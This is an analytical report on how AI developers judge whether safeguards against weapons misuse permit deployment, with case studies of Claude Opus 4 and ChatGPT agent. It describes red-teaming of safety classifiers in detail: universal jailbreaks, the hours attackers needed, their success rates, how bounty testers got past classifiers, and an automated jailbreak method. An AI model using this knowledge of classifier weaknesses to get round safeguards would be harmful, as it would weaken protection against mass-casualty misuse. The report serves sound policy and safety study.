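# Judging whether AI safeguards reduce risk enough to permit deployment

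## What a judgement of sufficiency involves

Companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to publish policies on when they will release a dangerous one. Under these policies, the developer names an ability that would make serious harm more likely, tests new models for it, and promises to put protective measures in place before publicly releasing a model with that ability. Twelve developers had such a policy by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. All twelve policies describe protective measures for deployment, and nine set conditions under which the developer would hold back a release.

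Most of the developers give no figure for how much protection is enough. They promise "robust" safeguards, or promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" or to an "acceptable" level. These words do not settle whether a particular model may be deployed. Somebody has to look at the evidence and decide, and that decision is the judgement of sufficiency.

The harms in question are rare and very large, but developers and lawmakers define them differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's Senate Bill 53, a state law on frontier AI, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number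 and refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A safeguard that is sufficient against one of these harms may not be sufficient against another.

### From threshold to decision

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training, enough for that person to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine offered then would not reach the threshold.

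Even this first step is uncertain. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed the threshold if the company could not show that the model was sufficiently below it.

If the chatbot has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that make harm from the model less likely. It may train the model to refuse, run a classifier (a second program that blocks dangerous answers), monitor accounts for misuse, or restrict who gets access. People or programs then try to defeat the safeguards, which is called red-teaming. Red-teamers most want to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to answer most forbidden questions in a domain. One answer is of limited use to a novice,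 because OpenAI's tests divide the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the first idea to release, and a novice would need help at several of them.

The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 people a year want to use the chatbot to make a weapon, that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success unaided, and that full help from the chatbot raises the chance to 1 in 100. Without safeguards, the chatbot adds 200 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 1.8 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards stop 98 per cent of these people, four still get help, and the chatbot adds 4 × 0.009 = 0.036 attacks a year, or about one every 28 years. No test of the safeguards can settle whether that is low enough.

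People making real decisions don't have most of these figures. Red-teamers can measure a figure like the 2 per cent, at least for the attacks they think of. Estimates of the number of would-be attackers and the value of the chatbot's help come from threat modelling and expert opinion, and a tenfold error in either changes the answer tenfold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that, because the science is still developing, the company's assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

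Developers record their reasoning in two main forms, safeguards reports and safety cases. A safeguards report describes the safeguards, the tests of them and the remaining risk. OpenAI's version must match each route to severe harm with the measures against it and list any notable limitations of the information. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers writing one must state their conclusion and show how the test results support it, whereas a safeguards report can leave readers to draw the conclusion from the results. Google DeepMind uses safety cases for models that reach its critical thresholds, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed them among the company's new processes.

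### Robust, acceptable, or no worse than the rest

An adequacy standard is the requirement a safeguard must meet before deployment. The table below shows how three developers word their standards. Anthropic appears twice because it changed its approach in 2026.

| Developer | Wording | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" | How well the safeguards hold |
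| OpenAI, 2025 | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" | How much risk remains |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | mitigations that bring "the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level" | How much risk remains, partly in comparison with other models |
| Anthropic, 2026 | a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" | How much the model raises the likelihood of harm |

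The standard in the last row is less binding than its wording suggests, because Anthropic addresses it to the whole industry. Anthropic itself commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections, and it expects to meet the industry standard but declines to guarantee that it will. OpenAI's wording may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

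"Robust" describes the safeguard. The term is useful because red-teamers can test robustness directly, by attacking the safeguard and counting the attacks that succeed. But robustness corresponds only to the 2 per cent in the example above. If the chatbot's help were ten times as valuable to an attacker, the safeguard would be just as robust, but the remaining risk would be ten times as large. Anthropic partly addressed this problem by spelling the phrase out in seven criteria, one of which compared the help an attacker could get from the model with the help available from other tools.

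"Acceptable" and "sufficiently minimize" describe the risk, so the judgement has to cover the whole risk calculation, including attackers, capability and harm as well as safeguards. This is closer to what the public cares about but further from anything a tester can measure. The two words in OpenAI's phrase also conflict, because to minimise a risk is to reduce it as far as possible, whereas "sufficiently" implies a point at which one may stop, without defining it.

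Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk from other existing models and tools. If a rival company offers an equally capable chatbot with no safeguards, all 200 would-be attackers from the earlier example can use that one instead. The guarded chatbot then adds almost nothing to the danger, and would add almost nothing even with its safeguards switched off.

There is a serious argument for this reasoning. Anthropic abandoned its earlier promise to bring its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, on the ground that society bears the risk of the whole industry. If one careful developer paused while the rest went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But every developer can make the same argument at once. Each adds little risk given what the others do, and the 1.8 extra attacks a year still happen.

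The companies set different limits on justifying deployment by comparison with other developers' models. OpenAI would lower its requirements only after rigorously confirming that another developer had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Even then, it would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk did not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the other developer. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a decision in which marginal risk plays a major role. Google DeepMind lists the capabilities and safeguards of other public models among its considerations for misuse, so the comparison is easier to invoke there than at the other two companies.

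### Reasonably practicable

British safety regulators have worked with the same difficulty for decades. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", and safety engineers usually express the aim as risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The accepted meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of a further precaution, and may leave the precaution out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice is somewhat greater than the risk seems to justify.

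The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, applies this duty using three bands of risk. An unacceptable risk rules out the activity, whatever its benefits, except in exceptional circumstances. People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of the benefits, provided the employer has reduced it as low as reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk is lower still, and the regulator does not usually press for further reductions. Its 2001 guidance puts the upper limit of the tolerable band at roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the lower limit at 1 in a million for both.

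Under the same guidance, an accident at a single industrial site that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If each attack killed 50 people, the example chatbot's rate of one attack in 28 years would be about 180 times that limit. Nobody has decided that a chatbot should meet the standard for a chemical plant, but the comparison shows that removing 98 per cent of the risk does not by itself make the remaining risk acceptable.

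Two features of the British approach have no firm counterpart in the AI policies. One is the upper limit, beyond which benefits normally cease to count. The other is the rule for stopping, which requires the employer to keep asking what the next precaution would cost while the risk is in the tolerable band. For the chatbot, that might mean asking whether the cost of identity checks on people with advanced biology questions would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they removed. Google DeepMind refers to proportionality, but as a balance between safety and innovation, without the British rule's deliberate tilt towards safety. British regulators can also draw on accident records and established good practice in each industry, an advantage AI developers lack, as there is hardly any record of AI-assisted weapons.

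Numbers of this kind also help staff apply a board's general statement of the risk it will accept, often called its "risk appetite". A board may state, for instance, that the company will not tolerate a material contribution to a mass-casualty attack. Managers can learn from this which risks deserve the board's attention, but a release team with a red-team result of 2 per cent cannot tell from it whether to launch. The team needs a test with a measurement, a limit and a consequence. For example, the policy of xAI, the developer of Grok, is to deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate is below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie. Anyone with the results can apply that test, though a model that lied in 49 per cent of the trials would pass. OpenAI takes a middle course by having staff choose a measure and a threshold for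 each safeguard. Someone still has to explain why safeguards that meet those thresholds keep the company within the risk its board accepts.

### Six questions for any case

Because the wording leaves so much open, much depends on how people apply it. Six questions illustrate this, and they can be asked about a reactor or a drug as well as a chatbot.

- How did the people involved read the standard? "Robust" might mean that no attack succeeds, or that attacks succeed but take more skill and patience than a novice has. A chatbot could pass on the second reading and fail on the first.
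- What evidence did they write down? Test results alone leave the reader to guess at the reasoning. The file should also show which attacks nobody tried and which figures were guesses.
- Who reviewed the evidence? A colleague on the product team, a separate internal committee and an outsider with no financial interest in the company may read the same pages and feel free to write very different things about them.
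- Who decided? At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, while the company's leadership makes the decision and accepts the residual risk. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate. In both companies the final word ordinarily belongs to people who also answer for the business.
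- What became of disagreement? Recorded dissent is a reviewer's written disagreement that stays in the file of the decision and that someone must answer. Anthropic sends internal feedback to the two officers along with the risk report, and afterwards to the board and the trust, but no step in that procedure obliges anyone to answer an objection in writing. Where experts differ over a number, such as how many people would attempt an attack, another method is structured expert judgment, a fixed procedure for eliciting, testing and combining their probability estimates.
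- What conditions came with the decision? The choice is seldom only between release and refusal. In a conditional release the developer limits deployment by user, function, scale or time while the adequacy of the safeguards is unresolved. The chatbot might go first to a few hundred vetted laboratories, or to everyone with its biology answers switched off. Such limits cut the risk at once, but they also need an owner and an end date, or the company may drift into full release without anyone having made the judgement.

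## Claude Opus 4: how Anthropic read "robust to persistent attempts"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, in May 2025. It applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model, before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them. ASL-3 included a Security Standard, which concerned theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a private copy. It also included a Deployment Standard, which concerned misuse and required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the company interpreted that phrase and argues that it had met the standard.

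### Why the stricter standard applied

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy such a weapon. Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below this threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the related test tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

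Anthropic could no longer show that Opus 4 couldn't help a novice build a weapon, so its policy required ASL-3, even though none of this proved that the model could provide such help. The company had already decided to use ASL-3 for its next leading model, partly to have the protections ready before they became necessary and partly to start finding their faults. It reserved the right to return to the weaker ASL-2 protections if later tests showed that they were sufficient.

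The rule is sensible because the tests that might settle whether a model is dangerous are slow. Looking back on this period, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and that by the time longer laboratory studies were complete, more powerful models were available. A developer that waited for proof of danger would be selling the model without safeguards in the meantime. But the rule determined only which standard applied, and Anthropic still had to judge whether its safeguards met that standard.

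### The seven criteria

The table sets out the seven criteria in Anthropic's policy, with what the company offered to satisfy each.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to do | What it offered for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Make a compelling case that it had sufficiently mapped the threats and the routes to catastrophic misuse | Consultations with outside experts, with the details kept internal |
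| Defence in depth | Build several layers, each designed to catch what the others missed | Refusal training, classifiers on questions and answers, then monitoring and bounties |
| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other tools | Human red-teaming of earlier classifiers, and tests of the release candidate |
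| Rapid remediation | Show that it would find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully helped an attacker | Experiments in retraining classifiers on new attacks |
| Monitoring | Specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range, and review it regularly | A list of developments to watch, and a reassessment at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Set criteria for giving vetted users weaker safeguards, with other controls providing equal assurance | Manual vetting, security requirements and continued monitoring |
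| Third-party environments | Document how it would meet the other criteria on partners' platforms | Internal documents, which it did not publish |

The criteria narrow the question, but someone must still decide what counts as "compelling" or "highly unlikely". Anthropic deliberately did not specify the hours of red-teaming, the testers' level of access or a pass mark. It reasoned that a principled pass mark would depend on other things, such as the quality of its monitoring and the speed of its response. This is fair, because a jailbreak matters less if the company notices and fixes it the same day. But without a pass mark, no red-team result would automatically have stopped the release.

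The monitoring criterion came closest to requiring a numerical threshold. Anthropic listed signs it would monitor, including public jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the number of bug bounty participants. If it learned of a change that weakened its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and act within 30 days. But the company set no level at which any of these signs would show that the system was outside the accepted range.

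### "Significant obstacles"

Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably read the overall standard in more than one way. It took "robust to persistent attempts" to mean that it had to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and deploy CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in those paths. It counted only the harm that AI added to what attackers could have done with the tools available in 2023.

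Anthropic considered and rejected two stricter readings. One would have required it to guard against every path to harm, including unlikely ones that might be far harder to block. The other would have required its safeguards to be 100 per cent effective against the threats it had identified.

Its best argument came from the text of the policy, which required Anthropic to monitor its defences and repair jailbreaks promptly. Those duties would be pointless if the standard allowed no jailbreak to succeed, so the standard cannot require complete effectiveness. The text gives less support for leaving some paths uncovered, because the first criterion required a map of the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system and made no explicit exception for unlikely ones, though the word "sufficiently" leaves some room to omit them.

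Anthropic also relied on the policy's statement that risk governance should be "proportional" and "iterative". It argued that the drawbacks of extraordinarily restrictive measures would outweigh their benefits. That may be true, but the company quantified neither, and it said elsewhere in the report that nobody could yet quantify the risk using solid real-world statistics. That makes it hard to show that a further precaution would be disproportionate to the risk. Anthropic's reading also doesn't favour precaution, as the British rule does.

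Anthropic's remaining argument was that almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak when it made the commitment, and that it understood the standard as a promise to end that. The tests below show that it largely did. But a model can be much harder to misuse than before and still be too easy to misuse.

The two rejected readings are also extremes, and Anthropic's own red-teaming criterion falls between them and the reading it chose. "Significant obstacles" describes the effort an attacker must make and "highly unlikely" describes the attacker's chance of success, so a safeguard can meet the first standard without meeting the second. A lock that takes 50 hours to pick is a significant obstacle, but a persistent burglar with a free month will still get in unless somebody notices him or changes the lock. How well Anthropic's reading works therefore depends on its monitoring and repairs.

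Anthropic published this interpretation and its conclusion that it had complied in the same document. The Responsible Scaling Officer decided with the chief executive whether the safeguards were sufficient, and was also responsible for settling questions of interpretation. According to the policy, the two would "likely" seek internal and external feedback before deciding a high-stakes issue. The public version of the report contains no reviewers' comments, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone argued for a stricter interpretation or how Anthropic responded if they did.

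### Dozens of questions over several weeks

To decide which paths were likely, Anthropic consulted specialists from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drew on a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It concluded that the most worrying weapons projects take weeks or months and often fail along the way. A non-expert would need substantial guidance throughout and would have to ask the model dozens of questions.

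An attacker who wants dozens of good answers from a guarded model needs a jailbreak that keeps working. Anthropic therefore focused on what it called highly effective universal jailbreaks, which leave the model's answers detailed and correct. Accuracy matters because novices usually cannot check scientific claims themselves, as Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

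Universality matters because an attacker may need many answers. Suppose an attacker needs 30 and has a jailbreak that works on nine questions in ten. If the attacker tries each question once and the successes are independent, they would get all 30 answers about 4 per cent of the time. Real attackers can rephrase a question and try again, so the time they need for each answer also matters.

Anthropic's main scenario was an attacker who finds a highly effective universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search. It listed six other routes and judged each of them unlikely:

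- finding such a jailbreak alone, well before bounty hunters and others do
- obtaining a secret one from someone else, for example on the black market
- abusing an exemption meant for a trusted customer
- stealing the model's weights
- using a copy that another thief has made widely available
- piecing together help from questions that look harmless

The reasoning behind these judgements is plausible. For instance, a black-market jailbreak would have to stay secret from everyone who might report it for a reward, and buying it would add to the risk of detection. But Anthropic gave no probabilities, and several routes that are each unlikely can together pose a substantial risk.

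The threat model also leaves out some dangers, such as an attacker using a jailbreak for one afternoon to obtain a good plan, then carrying it out over the following months without the model. Anthropic wrote that it was not in a position to have a confident view on how likely this was, and provisionally excluded it from the main analysis, although it believed that its safeguards gave some protection there too. Excluding it meant assuming the better case under uncertainty, whereas Anthropic had assumed the worse case when it could not rule out that Opus 4's abilities were dangerous.

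Anthropic set other limits deliberately. It said in its release announcement that the new measures were not meant to defend against non-universal jailbreaks or to stop users from extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the formula of a nerve agent. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, although the standard applied to all four CBRN categories.

### Two rounds of red-teaming

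The main safeguard was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, language models that check both the user's input and the main model's output. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Most of the evidence about them came from two rounds of human red-teaming.

For the first round, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype classifiers. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions on CBRN subjects and could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic counted 183 active participants over two months, according to its summary for general readers, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The researchers used usage logs to estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to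 7,417, and so reported it as over 3,000. No tester got answers to all ten questions that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. At a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's, no tester got answers to more than six.

One submission looked like a success at first, but the researchers found that a software error had let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the classifier flagged the answer. They concluded that testers must attack the whole system as well as the classifier, because an attacker can exploit a failure in any part.

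The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that only a single universal jailbreak counted as success, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. A partial jailbreak is less alarming under Anthropic's threat model, because a novice with six answers out of ten still lacks four. How much less alarming depends on which four are missing and whether the novice could get them from a textbook or a friend.

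Anthropic opened the second round to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It reported that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. No one finished in the first five days. Anthropic judged one of the four winning methods to be universal and another borderline.

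The volunteers' success rate of about 1 per cent (four out of 339) should not be applied to attackers, because many volunteers may have lost interest after a few hours, and someone set on mass murder might not. The hours of work are more informative, and they support two opposite conclusions. Before the classifiers, an attacker could look up a working jailbreak, so requiring 50 hours of skilled work is a very large improvement. But 50 hours is little more than a working week, and Anthropic itself expects a weapons project to last weeks or months. The people who put in those hours were good at jailbreaking, and an attacker who knows no biology may be too.

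The test favoured the participants in two ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer contained enough detail, and for the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker would have to find this out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and fix the weaknesses those users exposed.

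### How much a successful jailbreak is worth

Anthropic argued that successful jailbreaks gave an attacker less help than an unguarded model would. The company scored each answer by the number of expected technical details it contained. Summed over the eight questions, the average scores for jailbroken answers were about 69 per cent of those for the unguarded model. Anthropic described the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, at 4.8 against 4.4. It also acknowledged that much of the gap was likely because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. The scores therefore do not show how much more they could have extracted.

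In a small but more direct test, Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with only internet search.

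This is encouraging, especially since Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. But with eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that others would damage a model's answers as much.

### The classifiers Anthropic deployed

The most serious limitation of this evidence is that the red-teamers attacked different classifiers from the ones that guarded Opus 4. The prototype in the first round refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. For deployment, Anthropic used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms than in the public test. It acknowledged that either change might make the classifiers easier to defeat. The subject also changed, from chemical weapons in the public test to biological weapons in the product. Sharma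 and colleagues found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so results on one set may not carry over to another.

Anthropic tried to address the gap by running automated tests on the release candidate, the version it intended to ship. It used known jailbreaking methods to disguise 25 harmful biology questions, making about 10,000 test cases. The classifiers blocked 99.7 per cent of them. Anthropic also replayed attacks that had worked for earlier bounty hunters. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, blocked 93.1 per cent of these, and the release candidate blocked 98.3 per cent.

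These results make it less likely that the smaller classifiers were much weaker. But the tests used only known attacks, so they did not measure how well the new system would resist people who studied it and designed attacks for it. Anthropic did run a bounty programme before launch with the ASL-3 classifiers guarding an older model, Sonnet 3.7. The bounty hunters and other red-teamers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had a remedy for each.

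After the launch Anthropic continued the programme, with rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks. It calculated that if a good one took 50 hours, the top reward would be worth $520 an hour. The programme is meant to let people with the necessary skill earn more by reporting a jailbreak than by publishing or selling it. Anthropic could then retrain the classifiers on variations of the reported attack. In an experiment on about 16,000 prompts from the first round of red-teaming, retraining on the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Building and checking a new classifier took a few hours, though putting it into service could take days. Retraining also raised the rate of false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent.

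Overall, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This is the closest Anthropic came in the report to saying how much failure it would accept, and it gave no calculation for the figure. One day in five is about 73 days a year. An attacker who needs dozens of answers over two months could save up questions and ask them on the days when a jailbreak works. The forecast is therefore reassuring only if attackers need help almost every day, or if the available jailbreaks make the answers much worse. Anthropic expected at least some loss of quality, but it called for more research on how jailbreaks affect the help an attacker gets.

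### Tests after the release

Later results support Anthropic's claim about effort but undermine any stronger claim. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that his team had broken every leading system it tested. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. These figures come from expert attackers working on several developers' models, so they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 50 hours.

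Anthropic's researchers have built a new generation of the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that produced highly detailed answers to all the target questions. As in the first study, this result does not rule out partial successes.

The finding that most challenges Anthropic's argument came from UK AISI, which announced a fully automated way of developing universal jailbreaks. It believes this is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had measured the obstacles to attackers largely in hours of skilled human work. If a program can do that work, those hours no longer measure the difficulty, and Anthropic's argument depends more on spotting attacks and repairing the classifiers. UK AISI says it works with companies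 to improve their defences in response to its jailbreaks, so the finding may already have led to stronger safeguards.

### A "strong argument" instead

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had released Opus 4. The new policy, version 3, drops the seven criteria. For models that could help novices with chemical or biological weapons, it instead calls for the "strong argument" about small teams and catastrophic harm. That argument will probably have to include a strong case that attackers cannot "reliably, sustainably circumvent" the safeguards by jailbreaking. This wording addresses an attacker's chances of success more directly than "significant obstacles" did, and "sustainably" fits the 2025 threat model, in which an attacker needs weeks of help.

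Anthropic dropped the criteria because it had come to find lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models. Unlike a checklist, an argument can take account of a safeguard that nobody had thought of when the policy was written. But somebody has to judge whether the argument is strong. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic conceded that developers might differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. It thought the best solution was for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, Anthropic's own executives normally approve the risk reports that contain these arguments.

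The larger change was that version 3 separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends to the whole industry, and the "strong argument" is now part of the recommendations. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that it met the standard, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Version 3 has no equivalent duty that applies regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, one that could automate AI research, if it has either clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors or strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments of their own.

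Besides arguing that a single company's pause might leave the least careful developers in front, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous in practice. It could not show whether the biological risk from a model was low or high, so it had only a weak case for others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example, it cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found the highest level of protection against theft of model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

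Anthropic also defended the record of the old policy, which had pushed it to build the classifiers and shown that ASL-3 was feasible at a reasonable cost. That record is a good argument for firm commitments and, to some extent, against the rewrite. Anthropic hopes that publishing goals and grading itself on them will create the same pressure.

Critics focused on the promise Anthropic had dropped. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called the update the most significant so far and noted that the old policy had combined the safeguards needed for acceptable risk with a commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called the change "massive" and objected that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional. He said employees had told him that the company might revise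 the policy as it learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting something similar. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises by AI companies worthless.

Anthropic's public statements gave the critics some support. According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but this did not address the critics' complaint that the policy no longer required it to pause.

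For a model like Opus 4, the practical difference may be small, because the protections Anthropic promises to maintain include classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. The difference is greater at the next threshold, which covers models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make their safeguards strong enough to stop even well-funded teams of specialists from reliably jailbreaking them. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It says that it expects to meet its recommendation at the lower threshold, but does not say so for this one.

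## ChatGPT agent: how OpenAI decides that risk is "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The agent carries out tasks for a user by browsing the web, running code and reading files from services such as Google Drive. It was the first system that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, so before release, the company had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets out a procedure for judging the remaining risk but doesn't set a limit on it.

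### From a path to harm to a Safeguards Report

OpenAI begins this work when a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, even if nobody has formally decided that it has. Staff list the plausible ways the planned deployment could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each one. For each safeguard, they choose a measure of how well it works and a threshold for that measure.

Suppose that in one path to harm, a novice uses a jailbreak to get instructions for growing a virus. The safeguard might be a monitor that blocks dangerous answers, the measure might be the share of dangerous answers it catches in a test, and the threshold might be 95 per cent. The framework does not explain how staff should get from a tolerable amount of risk to a figure like 95 per cent.

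OpenAI can make three kinds of claim to show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm. It must make at least one of them for each plausible known path to such harm.

| Claim | Meaning | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model | Red-teamers' successes for a given amount of effort, results of jailbreak bounties |
| Usage monitoring | Monitors and staff stop users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale | Share of misuse detected, time taken to patch a known jailbreak |
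| Trust-based access | The people who have access will not use it to cause severe harm | Gradual release to wider groups, with monitoring for abuse |

A separate list of claims covers misaligned models, which might cause the harm without a malicious user. That list became important in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Staff compile the results in a Safeguards Report, which must assess the residual risk, though not necessarily as a number. Before version 2, OpenAI judged safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model. It now calls that approach flawed, probably because a model can refuse every plainly worded test question and still answer after a jailbreak.

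### What the Safety Advisory Group weighs

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers four kinds of evidence:

- the model's level of capability, from a separate Capabilities Report
- the severe harms that could follow, from the threat model and, where needed, expert advice
- the safeguards and their effectiveness, from the Safeguards Report
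- the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same threshold, including any public evidence of their safeguards

The group then recommends deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If it is unsure, it can ask for further tests. If it finds the safeguards insufficient, it can recommend stronger ones or different conditions of deployment. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The group may seek independent expert opinions, but it does not have to.

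### Who decides, and who can overrule

The group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any question the group has to decide. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. But the framework has no rule for recording a member's dissent and does not require leadership to answer the group in writing when it rejects a recommendation.

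Appendix B adds that leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster". This rule has a good reason, since a committee should not be able to block an urgent safety measure by failing to meet. But the rule is not limited to emergencies or to decisions that reduce risk, so as written it would also let the chief executive approve a launch without waiting for the group.

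The appendix provides a fast track for emergencies, but not for urgent launches. If a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for instance because of a new discovery about a model, OpenAI can ask the group to process the report urgently while the group's chair works with leadership on an immediate response.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process. It can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions, but a launch does not need the committee's advance approval. In a November 2026 account of its new processes, OpenAI described the committee's role more loosely, writing that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the committee.

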